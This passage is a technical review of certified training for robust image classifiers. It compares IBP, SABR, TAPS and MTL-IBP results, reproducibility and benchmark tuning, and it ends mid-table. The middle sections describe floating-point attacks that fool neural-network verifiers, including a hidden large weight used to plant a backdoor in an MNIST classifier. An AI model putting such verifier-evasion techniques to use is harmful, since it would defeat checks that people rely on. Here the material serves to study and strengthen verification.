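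These differences still reflect verification as well as training, because the IBP figures come from IBP bounds and the others from much stronger verifiers. For 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained an IBP network and certified 56.14% with MN-BaB, which makes the gain over IBP 7.6 points, still a large difference. For 8/255, Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on Shi and colleagues' released IBP network and certified 35.30%, slightly more than the 35.25% they list for SABR in the same appendix table. MTL-IBP's 35.44% exceeds the re-verified IBP figure by 14 test images out of 10,000. Training on the small box did help, since SABR's natural accuracy was three points higher than IBP's. But the re-verified IBP result contradicts the SABR paper's claim to outperform all existing methods in both accuracies.

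Most of the progress at 2/255 also came early. COLT, as retrained in 2022, reached 61.88% certified accuracy with a network of 2.1 million weights. CC-IBP reached 63.78% with CNN7, which has about 17 million. Three years of new losses, a larger network and batch normalisation together added 1.9 percentage points.

The tuned settings fit the difference between the radii. At 8/255 the researchers chose large values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ and a short attacked part, all of which bring the methods close to IBP. The certificates show the same thing. De Palma and colleagues verified their networks with three levels of effort:

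| Network | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |

Interval bounds cannot certify any test image for the 2/255 networks, even though interval bounds were part of their training. The gains at this radius depend on verifiers that did not exist in 2018. At 8/255, a strong verifier adds about one percentage point.

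SortNet, a 2022 architecture with special activation functions that limit how far a perturbation can spread, produced a better certified network at 8/255 than any of these losses, and the best overall. It reached 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy. At 2/255 it did much worse than networks trained with these losses, with 67.72% natural and 56.94% certified accuracy.

### Tuning, repeated runs and baselines

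De Palma and colleagues state that they tuned their main results on the test images, and call this "seemingly standard practice in the area". They cite papers by Gowal, Zhang, Shi and Müller and their colleagues as precedents. Tuning on the test set can exploit chance differences between networks, which matters far more when a method leads by half a point than when it leads by ten.

The study with held-out images is only a partial check, because it used them to choose $\alpha$ but kept the other settings from the earlier tuning. At 2/255, the chosen values gave certified accuracies of 63.33% to 63.70%, so the large gain does not depend on picking $\alpha$ with the test set. At 8/255, choosing $\alpha$ on held-out images gave a lower value for MTL-IBP, which raised natural accuracy from 53.35% to 57.15% and lowered certified accuracy from 35.44% to 33.84%.

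Few experiments were repeated. De Palma and colleagues ran CC-IBP and MTL-IBP three more times, but only at 8/255. CC-IBP's certified accuracy ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%, with a mean of 35.06%. Mao and colleagues repeated only their best method in each of four settings, because some experiments took up to ten GPU-days. Over three runs, STAPS averaged 62.72% at 2/255, with a standard deviation of 0.23. TAPS averaged 34.57% at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.46, below the 35.10% in the main table. Mao and colleagues' own IBP network reached 34.60% at this radius, so on average TAPS had no lead in certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues report no repeated runs for SABR, but their appendix gives slightly different accuracies from the main table (62.57% instead of 62.84% at 2/255), apparently from a second set of networks.

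The papers on SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP took the figures for competing methods in their main comparisons from earlier publications, which used different verifiers and sometimes different architectures. The training times are also unreliable. De Palma and colleagues list 141,000 seconds for STAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the original paper gives that time for TAPS and about 48,000 seconds for STAPS.

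On TinyImageNet, copied baseline results made CC-IBP's advantage look much larger than it was. De Palma and colleagues' main table lists CC-IBP at 38.61% natural and 26.39% certified accuracy, while the best earlier figures, from STAPS, were 28.98% and 22.16%. They then tuned SABR themselves, again on the evaluation images. Müller and colleagues had used $\lambda = 0.4$ and a weight penalty of $10^{-6}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a penalty 50 times as strong, SABR's natural accuracy rose from 28.85% to 38.68% and its certified accuracy from 20.46% to 25.85%. With these settings, SABR matched CC-IBP in natural accuracy and trailed it by about half a point in certified accuracy.

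## 2021 to 2026: running old code again and checking the certificates

Researchers often copy a rival's reported results because rerunning the rival's code is a lot of work, especially as the code ages. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) describe trying to repeat a large comparison of verifiers and getting only part of it to run. Even when the code runs, a verifier can report a proof that fails on the actual machine, because the mathematics behind a certificate assumes real numbers, while computers round most results.

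### Trying to run VeriGauge

The comparison comes from *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey that appeared at a security conference in 2023. Its toolkit, VeriGauge, runs about 20 verification and training methods. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Li and colleagues tested the verifiers on seven architectures, each trained once on PGD attacks and once with CROWN-IBP. They used 100 test images and gave each verifier up to 60 seconds per image. The time limit had a large effect. On the biggest network trained with CROWN-IBP, with about 200,000 neurons, interval bounds certified 28% of the images and the two complete verifiers certified none.

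Moulton and colleagues began with a current computer and an RTX 4090 graphics card. The installation script required library versions that the usual repositories no longer offered. The code uses a TensorFlow module that was removed in version 2, so it needs TensorFlow 1, which does not support Python 3.8 or newer, and current operating systems no longer supply Python 3.7. After they assembled the old packages, the toolkit still could not use the graphics card because the installed NVIDIA software was too new. They then found an older computer with a GTX 1080, the card that Li and colleagues had used for MNIST.

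On the older computer, a command that started seven methods, including IBP, used up the main memory, so Moulton and colleagues added 64 GB of swap space on disk. The process then crashed when it tried to reserve 18.5 GB on a graphics card with 8 GB. The newer computer's card has 24 GB, but that computer lacked the right software. The crash is not evidence that IBP itself needs so much memory, since the same command ran six other methods and IBP later completed in a separate test. Eventually 16 tests more or less ran, including IBP, CROWN and CROWN-IBP.

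### Slight discrepancies

Moulton and colleagues examined only one test closely, a verifier called kReLU on a seven-layer MNIST network with five sets of weights. They compared these accuracies with the survey's website:

| Training of the network | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.05% | 95.00% |
| PGD, radius 0.1 | 98.00% | 98.00% |
| CROWN-IBP, radius 0.1 | 96.89% | 96.00% |
| PGD, radius 0.3 | 83.27% | 78.00% |
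| CROWN-IBP, radius 0.3 | 35.87% | 28.00% |

They consider some of these differences profound and see them as a sign that the survey is hard to reproduce. But the table gives natural accuracies, which have nothing to do with verification. (The paper describes the five labels as levels of attack. In the survey, they stand for the way each network was trained.)

The number of test images probably explains the differences, and the same code and weights could easily have produced both columns. All five re-run figures are whole percentages, as expected from 100 images, while most of the originals have decimals that 100 images cannot produce. If a network classifies 35.87% of the full test set correctly, its accuracy on 100 random images has a standard error of 4.8 points. The re-run result of 28% is therefore only 1.6 standard errors below the original, and the 78% in the row above is 1.4 standard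 errors below its original.

Moulton and colleagues may also have misread the log files. They quote one line, "7900 True 0 60.05 1", and interpret it as a successful proof in which 60.05 is an upper bound on the network's output. The survey's time limit was 60 seconds, so 60.05 is more likely a running time. The line would then mean that the network classified image 7,900 correctly and that the verifier ran out of time before proving anything. They also report that they could not find the test for "Empirical Robust Accuracy". This is probably the accuracy under PGD, which is on their own list of tests that ran.

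The study is good evidence that research software quickly becomes hard to run. By 2024, the toolkit for a survey first posted in 2020 needed an outdated version of Python and, for Moulton and colleagues, an outdated graphics card. The study is not evidence that the survey's figures were wrong, because they never compared certified accuracies. Even a perfect re-run on a faster computer could give different certified accuracies, because it would finish more proofs in 60 seconds.

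They recommend containers, among other remedies, which package a program with all its libraries. A container would have avoided the conflicts between Python and TensorFlow, but not the driver problem, because the driver is installed on the host computer. Releasing the trained weights is a simpler safeguard for certified training. Others can check them later with a newer verifier, as Müller and colleagues did with the IBP network of Shi and colleagues.

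### What an incomplete verifier guarantees

Moulton and colleagues also wrongly claim that an incomplete verifier is unsuitable for certification because it cannot rule out adversarial examples even when it reports that a network is robust. If this were true, IBP certificates would not guarantee robustness.

The survey they tested gives the correct definition. Li and colleagues require every deterministic verifier, complete or incomplete, to return "not verified" whenever the box contains an adversarial example, so a "verified" result proves that the box contains none.

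A certificate does not show that the predicted class is right. Researchers check predictions against the labels on a test set, but there are no labels in practical use. Cullen and colleagues point out that an image can receive a certificate even after an attacker has changed it.

### How rounding breaks a proof

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network with about 7 significant digits (single precision) or 16 (double precision). They round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$. In double precision the result is 0, because 2,020 is too small to change $10^{20}$. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 2,020.

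To exploit this effect, they built a small network in which one neuron computes $\omega - \omega + 1$ for a huge weight $\omega$. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, whereas the verifier's solver may add the numbers in another order and get 0. The network changes its classification within the box, but the verifier, MIPVerify, missed this for all 8,500 combinations of settings and with each of three solvers. Zombori and colleagues also showed how to hide the huge weight by spreading it over 20 or 50 layers, and used the trick to add a backdoor to an ordinary MNIST classifier. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this particular attack.

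Such a network has to be built deliberately, so the attack matters when someone submits a network for certification and has a reason to cheat. It does not cast doubt on the published accuracies of networks that researchers trained themselves, because ordinary weights tolerate small numerical changes well.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that they had trained normally, without changing the weights. Their method looks for an image that the verifier only just accepts:

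1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify still reports it as robust, but would reject it if the brightness changed by less than one part in ten million.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the box where the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change the pixels around this point by random amounts of at most $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$ until rounding errors tip the prediction.

The attack was tested on 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five implementations of the same convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics cards. It found an adversarial example that contradicted the verifier in 82 of the 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded for 25 of 32 images with Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, and for 6 of 32 with another algorithm on the same card. Whether a certificate holds can therefore depend on the software library used to run the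 network.

Loose bounds gave some protection against rounding errors, because a bound that is too pessimistic by 0.1 still holds after a rounding error of a millionth. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard were also able to fool CROWN when they could design the network themselves.

### Is the effect large enough to matter?

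Ordinary rounding probably has a negligible effect on published certified accuracies. Jia and Rinard had to darken each image to bring it to the edge of robustness, and test images rarely lie there by chance. The largest margin that their random changes overcame was 0.00032. If, rather pessimistically, the smallest margins of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about three images would have a margin below 0.00032, which is 0.03 percentage points of certified accuracy. Even MTL-IBP's lead of only 14 images over the re-verified IBP network at 8/255 is larger than that.

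Rounding can also invalidate a proof whose conclusion is true. A branch-and-bound verifier stops splitting a subproblem as soon as its computed lower bound is above zero, so some of these bounds will be barely positive. If the exact bound is slightly negative, the proof has a gap. But the true margin is usually higher than the bound, so the image is probably safe anyway.

This estimate covers only small errors in otherwise correct programs. Numerical problems can be worse in unusual networks. Jia and Rinard mention that MIPVerify returned invalid numbers for some networks from which other researchers had removed some of the weights.

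### Outward rounding and its cost

The standard remedy for rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact bounds. This suits IBP well because it already computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron.

Deep learning libraries don't usually let the user choose the direction of rounding. A verifier can instead compute normally and then widen each interval by a limit on the rounding error. For a neuron that adds up $n$ products $w_i h_i$, a standard limit is

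$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \;\le\; \frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i h_i|$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation, about $6\cdot 10^{-8}$ in single precision and $10^{-16}$ in double precision. A neuron with 576 inputs needs a margin of about 0.003% of the sum in single precision. With 32,768 inputs the margin is 0.2%, and later layers treat it as an extra perturbation and may enlarge it. Double precision makes the margins tiny, but most graphics cards compute much more slowly with it. *TAO* (2025), a method for comparing network outputs across devices, limits the rounding error of each operation separately, because carrying the limits through a whole deep network is impractical.

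The verifier PyRAT illustrates the trade-off between speed and soundness. In the 2025 verifier competition it ran on ordinary processors, and its developers stated that its results were sound under floating-point arithmetic (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 they entered it on a computer with a graphics card, but they claimed this soundness only for ordinary processors.

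Outward rounding in the verifier also solves only half of the problem, because the resulting proof is about an ideal network with exact arithmetic, and the deployed network makes rounding errors of its own. To cover those errors, the verifier must model how the deployed program computes its sums. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers do this for plain sums of products, but that Winograd convolution or a less precise number format would invalidate the result. They also warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary gives no guarantee. Their cleanest solution is to train networks whose weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes all numerical errors, so the verifier and the deployed network agree exactly. Researchers have studied the training of such networks much less.

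### When verifiers disagree

The annual verifier competition (VNN-COMP) runs several programs on the same problems, so it can reveal errors of any kind. In 2021, several tools gave contradictory answers. The rules did not yet require a tool to submit the adversarial example it claimed to have found, so the organisers could not check which answer was right. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), they marked a tool's answer wrong if it contradicted all the others. If only two tools had finished and they disagreed, the organisers ignored the case. They acknowledged that a tool that disagreed with all the others might have been correct.

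Under the current rules, a tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Until 2025, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove that a box was safe while another submitted a point just outside it, and both could count as correct.

Ladner and colleagues closed this gap in 2026. The input point must now lie exactly inside the box, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output falls short of the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its score, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the program that runs the network.

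The 2026 results of some of the 13 tools show how much reliability varies:

| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The table does not separate these from false proofs, though only false proofs would inflate certified accuracy. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second without a recorded error.

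The low error count for α,β-CROWN is reassuring for certified training, because researchers use this tool to certify their networks. If it made errors at the same rate on CIFAR-10, about three of 10,000 answers would be wrong. Undecided images matter far more, since α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 images for the six networks behind the competition's benchmark on certified training. On one wide network at 2/255, it left 14.33% of the images undecided, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.28% to almost 75%.

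However, the competition is better at catching false counterexamples than false proofs. A tool that wrongly reports a proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples many points, improves the most suspicious ones and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. These answers may well be right, but they aren't proofs, and the tool's developer describes them as unsound, since no sample covers a whole box. The organisers still credited SobolBox with 204 properties shown to hold, and it had only two recorded errors overall.

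Two of the benchmarks address this problem. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, so the correct answers are known in advance, and the other contains planted counterexamples that attacks such as PGD rarely find. The organisers want to explore using known answers as ground truth in future editions. In the longer term, they want to require a proof that another program could check for every property that a tool reports as true.

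### Stricter reporting in a 2026 study

Xie and Alanwar (2026) combine several of these safeguards in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*. They apply IBP to networks that read a text word by word and update an internal state $h$ at each step, and ask whether interval bounds stay useful however long the text is. In the simplest case, the update is $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t$, where $a_t$ and $u_t$ depend on the current input.

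How loose the bounds become depends on the form of the update. If each part of the state has its own factor $a_t$ between 0 and 1, as in the Mamba architecture, repeating the step adds no looseness beyond that of the bounds on $a_t$ and $u_t$. If the update rotates the state, interval bounds can fail completely. In one example, the true state never moves further than 4.7 times the perturbation radius, but the IBP radius is 13 times the perturbation radius after 10 steps and about 23,000 times after 50, because each step encloses a rotated box in a larger one.

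Xie and Alanwar fixed the criteria for their experiments in advance and state that they report every failure. For example, they trained small networks on a bound that covers repeated contexts of any length. One architecture kept more than 80% natural accuracy with every random seed, but Mamba fell below 78% with two of three seeds, which would not have been visible if they had reported only the best run.

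They also state that their certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the single-precision version that a user would run. They computed the bounds in double precision and, with some listed exceptions, checked the reported certificates again with outward rounding. This check relies on one assumption about the accuracy of the mathematical library, which they tested by measurement.

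## 2024 and 2025: one code base for all methods and what became of the reported gains

By 2024 most comparisons between certified training methods relied on figures copied from earlier papers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev replaced these with results from new runs. They released their library, CTBENCH, in 2024 and published the paper about it at ICML in 2025. The library includes six certified training methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP. The group trained CNN7 networks with all six methods using the same code, tuned each method's settings and verified every network with the same procedure.

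They conclude that almost every method outperforms its published figures, and that the lead of recent methods over older ones shrinks considerably. The first conclusion is mostly right for certified accuracy, but at 2/255 much of the improvement came with a loss of natural accuracy. The second is right for MNIST and for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the lead was already small. The lead was large on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and most of it remained.

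### Quoted figures, under-tuned methods and overfitting

Certification makes new runs expensive. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao, Balauca and Vechev needed about 10 hours to train the MTL-IBP network on one graphics card and 75 hours to certify it. They object that the quoted figures come from different verifiers with different time limits. Their own 2/255 networks show how much this can matter:

| Trained with | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Under attack |
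|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

IBP ranks first and MTL-IBP last when the networks are evaluated with interval bounds, but the order reverses with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. Comparing IBP's accuracy from interval bounds with MTL-IBP's from MN-BaB therefore overstates MTL-IBP's lead over IBP by 1.8 points on these networks.

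The choice between two strong verifiers hardly matters. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the verifier that De Palma and colleagues had used, on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, both certified the same 6,436 of 10,000 images, and 15 others were certified by only one verifier. At 8/255, both certified the same 3,537 images, and nine others were certified by only one. Their objection therefore applies mainly to quoted figures that rest on interval bounds or similar ones, such as those for IBP and CROWN-IBP, and much less to comparisons among SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP.

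Mao, Balauca and Vechev also argue that existing papers "systematically under-tune hyperparameters", because a new method only has to beat the baselines. This criticism covers their own work, since Vechev co-wrote the SABR and TAPS papers and Mao is the first author of the TAPS paper. That makes it more credible, as does the fact that MTL-IBP, another group's method, had the highest certified accuracy in three of the five settings.

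The remaining problem they raise is overfitting, which they counter with an L1 penalty, a loss term proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The tuned penalty strengths suggest that overfitting depends on the perturbation radius. Every certified method used some penalty on MNIST, on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all six used none, presumably because networks that misclassify half of the unperturbed images have little room to overfit.

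### Two faults in batch normalisation

Batch normalisation depends on each neuron's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found two ways in which existing code got these statistics wrong.

The first fault appears with gradient accumulation. If a batch of 128 images does not fit into the graphics card's memory, the program splits it into sub-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. The sum is the same as for the whole batch unless the network uses batch normalisation, which changes the result because each sub-batch gets its own mean and standard deviation.

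Suppose a neuron has the values 0, 2, 8 and 10 for four images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 4.1, so the normalised values are −1.2, −0.7, 0.7 and 1.2. If the batch is split into (0, 2) and (8, 10), each half has a standard deviation of 1, and the normalised values become −1, 1, −1 and 1. The neuron is now on for the second image and off for the third, the reverse of before. An interval radius of 0.5 shrinks to 0.12 with the statistics of the whole batch but stays at 0.5 with those of the halves. Real sub-batches are larger and random, so the distortion is usually much smaller, but the network still trains on noisier statistics than one would expect from the stated batch size.

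The second fault affects losses with several terms. For MTL-IBP, the program sends unperturbed images, attacked images and intervals through the network before it updates the weights. If every pass over images resets the statistics, the program computes the attack loss and the IBP loss on two slightly different networks.

Resetting the statistics can also hide the attack from later layers during training. For example, a neuron might have a mean of 1 over the unperturbed batch, and the attack might raise its value by 0.4 for every image. If the program subtracts the unperturbed mean, and we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the neuron's value for an average image is 0 without the attack and 0.4 with it. If the program recomputes the mean on the attacked images, it subtracts 1.4 and the attacked value is 0 again, so the later layers train as if the attack had not changed this neuron.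 After training, the network uses fixed statistics, so the shift reappears.

Computing the statistics once from the whole unperturbed batch, and keeping them until the next batch, fixes both faults. Mao, Balauca and Vechev's library does this by default, according to its documentation, which also recommends recomputing the statistics over the full training set after each epoch.

### What the search could not find

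For CIFAR-10, training lasted 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255, and the radius grew during half of the epochs. For each method, Mao, Balauca and Vechev searched a grid of six strengths for the L1 penalty, four weights for the robust loss and a few method-specific values. They chose the settings with the highest certified accuracy on the same images they used for the final results. The printed grid omits a penalty of zero, but the tuned networks at 8/255 use it, so the list must be incomplete.

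At small radii, giving the ordinary loss a constant weight of up to 30% (the equivalent of kappa) improved both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin. However, only the newer methods ended up using this mixture. The tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP networks use no ordinary loss in any of the five settings, apart from the first epoch on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

The group searched some settings less thoroughly than others. For SABR, they mostly kept the published size of the small box, $\lambda$, and sometimes tried larger values in steps of 0.1, but never smaller ones. On TinyImageNet they therefore stayed at $\lambda = 0.4$ and reached 30.58% natural and 20.96% certified accuracy, which is 8.1 and 4.9 points below De Palma and colleagues' retuned SABR network with $\lambda = 0.01$. CTBENCH's comparison with the literature omits that network and lists only the lower figures from the original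 SABR paper. MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in certified accuracy on this dataset therefore looks like 6.8 points instead of 1.9.

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search covered values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for $\alpha$, the weight on the IBP loss. All three are larger than the 0.004 used for the published network. The search selected 0.01, the lowest of the three, so a smaller value may give a better trade-off.

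### CIFAR-10 before and after

The table gives natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, CTBENCH | 8/255, published | 8/255, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.94%, 34.97% | 48.51%, 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 67.60%, 57.11% | 46.29%, 33.38% | 48.25%, 32.59% |
| SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 52.38%, 35.13% | 52.71%, 35.34% |
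| MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 53.35%, 35.44% | 54.28%, 35.41% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points. A better verifier could not close the gap between these two networks, because attacks on the IBP network succeed on 43.90% of the images, which limits its certified accuracy to 56.10%.

The two-point drop in the lead comes mostly from the change of verifier. IBP's published 52.85% was certified with interval bounds. Mao, Balauca and Vechev's IBP network reaches 54.22% with the same kind of bounds and 55.99% with MN-BaB. New training therefore accounts for 1.4 points of the improvement and the verifier for 1.8. Since MTL-IBP also gained 1.2 points, new training helped IBP and MTL-IBP about equally. The TAPS paper had reported 56.14% for an IBP network certified with MN-BaB two years before the ICML paper. MTL-IBP's published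 lead over that baseline was 7.1 points, and its lead over IBP in CTBENCH is larger.

The CROWN-IBP row is less informative. Mao, Balauca and Vechev credit both published results to Xu and colleagues' faster version of the method. But the figures at 2/255 match those of Zhang and colleagues' earlier network, which had a different architecture and kept the tight bounds until the end of training. CTBENCH uses the faster version's shortcut, loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of the margin for each class. Kaulen and colleagues later found that CROWN-IBP generally does better on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion, which may help explain why CTBENCH's version lost 0.8 points of certified accuracy at 8/255. Müller and colleagues had certified 58.2% at 2/255 with the older released network and a strong verifier, about a point more than CTBENCH's 57.11%.

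At 8/255, IBP and MTL-IBP differ by only 13 certified test images. The new code and the search made no visible difference for IBP here, since Müller and colleagues had already certified 35.30% with Shi and colleagues' released network. But the gap in natural accuracy widened from 4.4 points in the published results to 5.8 in CTBENCH. MTL-IBP therefore still has an advantage at this radius, because it certifies about as many images as IBP and classifies many more unperturbed images correctly.

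In accuracy, certified networks also remain far behind networks trained only to resist attacks. EDAC, an adversarial training method that Mao, Balauca and Vechev included for reference, reached 78.95% natural and 42.48% adversarial accuracy at 8/255. The best adversarial accuracy among the certified methods was 36.11%, for SABR. The verifier could not certify the EDAC network on any of the first ten images.

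### From 8.15% to 2.48%

The most prominent example of the shrinking lead over IBP is MNIST at radius 0.3. In the published results, IBP failed to certify 6.90% of the images, and the best recent methods failed on 6.38%. Mao, Balauca and Vechev divide the first error by the second and get an advantage of 8.15%. With their own networks, the errors are 6.20% for IBP and 6.05% for TAPS, and the advantage is 2.48%. These percentages measure how much larger IBP's error is than the other method's. As a share of IBP's error, the reduction fell from 7.5% to 2.4%.

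The lead fell from 52 test images to 15. IBP now has higher certified accuracy than two of the newer methods, SABR (93.68%) and STAPS (93.64%), and CROWN-IBP ties with MTL-IBP at 93.90%. IBP's natural accuracy also rose from 97.67% to 98.54%, within 0.2 points of the best method. In this setting, most of the reported progress disappears once the old baseline is tuned properly.

The same calculation gives a different picture elsewhere. The table compares IBP with the best of the four newer methods in each column:

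| Setting | Lead, published | Lead, CTBENCH | Relative, published | Relative, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points | 8.15% | 2.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points | 28.3% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points | 11.1% | 10.9% |

The leads that mostly vanished were originally about half a point, and the two large leads remain. The abstract's statement that the claimed advantage "drops significantly" is true of only two of the table's four rows.

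Another TinyImageNet result does support CTBENCH. The certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a 2019 method tested in its faster 2020 version, rose from 17.93% to 22.14%, and its natural accuracy rose from 25.62% to 28.44%. CROWN-IBP trailed TAPS by almost three points in the published figures, but in CTBENCH it is slightly ahead of TAPS and only 0.2 points behind STAPS, both methods from 2023.

### Where the new networks are worse

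There are 30 combinations of method and setting, and in 26 of them Mao, Balauca and Vechev's certified accuracy is higher than the published one. The four exceptions are:

| Setting | Method | Published | CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | MTL-IBP | 98.38% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TAPS | 61.56% | 61.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 33.38% | 32.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.44% | 35.41% |

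The two MTL-IBP differences are one and three images, which is negligible. CROWN-IBP's loss at 8/255 is the only substantial one.

Natural accuracy is worse than published in 14 of the 30 combinations. At 2/255 it fell for every method except IBP: by 3.9 points for CROWN-IBP, 2.7 for STAPS, 1.4 for SABR, 1.3 for MTL-IBP and 0.7 for TAPS. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at this radius rose by 1.2 points, about as much as its natural accuracy fell. One would expect this trade-off from a search for certified accuracy with larger values of $\alpha$, and it is hard to call the result a new state of the art. Only 14 of the 30 networks improve on the published results in both accuracies. TAPS at 2/255 and MTL-IBP on MNIST at 0.1 are worse in both.

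### Three seeds

The main results are single runs. In an early version, Mao, Balauca and Vechev explained that each method takes days to train and certify, and that "statistical significance is not necessary" because they propose no new algorithm. This is a weak argument for a benchmark whose purpose is to compare methods that are tenths of a point apart. The ICML version adds means and standard deviations over three seeds, here for CIFAR-10:

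| Method | 2/255, natural | 2/255, certified | 8/255, natural | 8/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.85% ± 0.72 | 55.32% ± 0.68 | 48.74% ± 0.23 | 34.99% ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.56% ± 0.04 | 56.69% ± 0.58 | 48.24% ± 0.09 | 32.49% ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 77.82% ± 0.28 | 63.62% ± 0.22 | 52.51% ± 0.38 | 34.97% ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 74.76% ± 0.34 | 61.37% ± 0.09 | 49.82% ± 0.28 | 34.89% ± 0.40 |
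| STAPS | 76.88% ± 0.15 | 63.96% ± 0.27 | 51.46% ± 0.25 | 35.32% ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.91% ± 0.16 | 64.00% ± 0.37 | 53.72% ± 0.49 | 35.23% ± 0.18 |

At 8/255, the certified accuracies of five methods lie within half a point of each other. The spread between seeds is about as large, so the order of these methods is not meaningful. STAPS, for example, ranked fifth in the main results but has the highest mean over seeds. Only CROWN-IBP is clearly behind the rest. Natural accuracies differ by much more than the spread between seeds, and MTL-IBP also has the highest natural accuracy.

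At 2/255, MTL-IBP, STAPS and probably SABR have about the same certified accuracy. All three are more than eight percentage points ahead of IBP, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The repeated runs weaken the claim that almost all methods surpass the literature. At 8/255, four of the six means are below the published figures, and IBP's is only 0.02 points above. Comparing means with published figures slightly understates CTBENCH's gains, because the published figures are often the best of several runs. CTBENCH's IBP result is 0.6 points higher than the mean of Shi and colleagues' five runs, 34.42%, although part of this gain comes from the stronger verifier. The claim has better support at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, where five of the six means exceed the published figures.

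### Corrected code or better settings?

Mao, Balauca and Vechev argue that the harm done by faults in batch normalisation cannot be cleanly separated from the harm done by poor settings. Settings chosen for faulty code may not suit corrected code, so correcting the code alone can make a network worse.

They do give one intermediate figure, for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. Certified accuracy went from the published 93.10% to 93.18% before tuning and to 93.80% after it, so tuning accounts for nearly 90% of the gain. But the faults should matter least for IBP, because it uses no attacked images that could change the statistics between loss terms. The result is therefore weak evidence about SABR or MTL-IBP.

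The comparison on a second network, the five-layer CNN5, includes both of these methods. Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained it with their own library and with De Palma and colleagues' code and settings, apparently on MNIST at 0.3:

| Method | CTBENCH: natural, certified | De Palma and colleagues' code: natural, certified | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|
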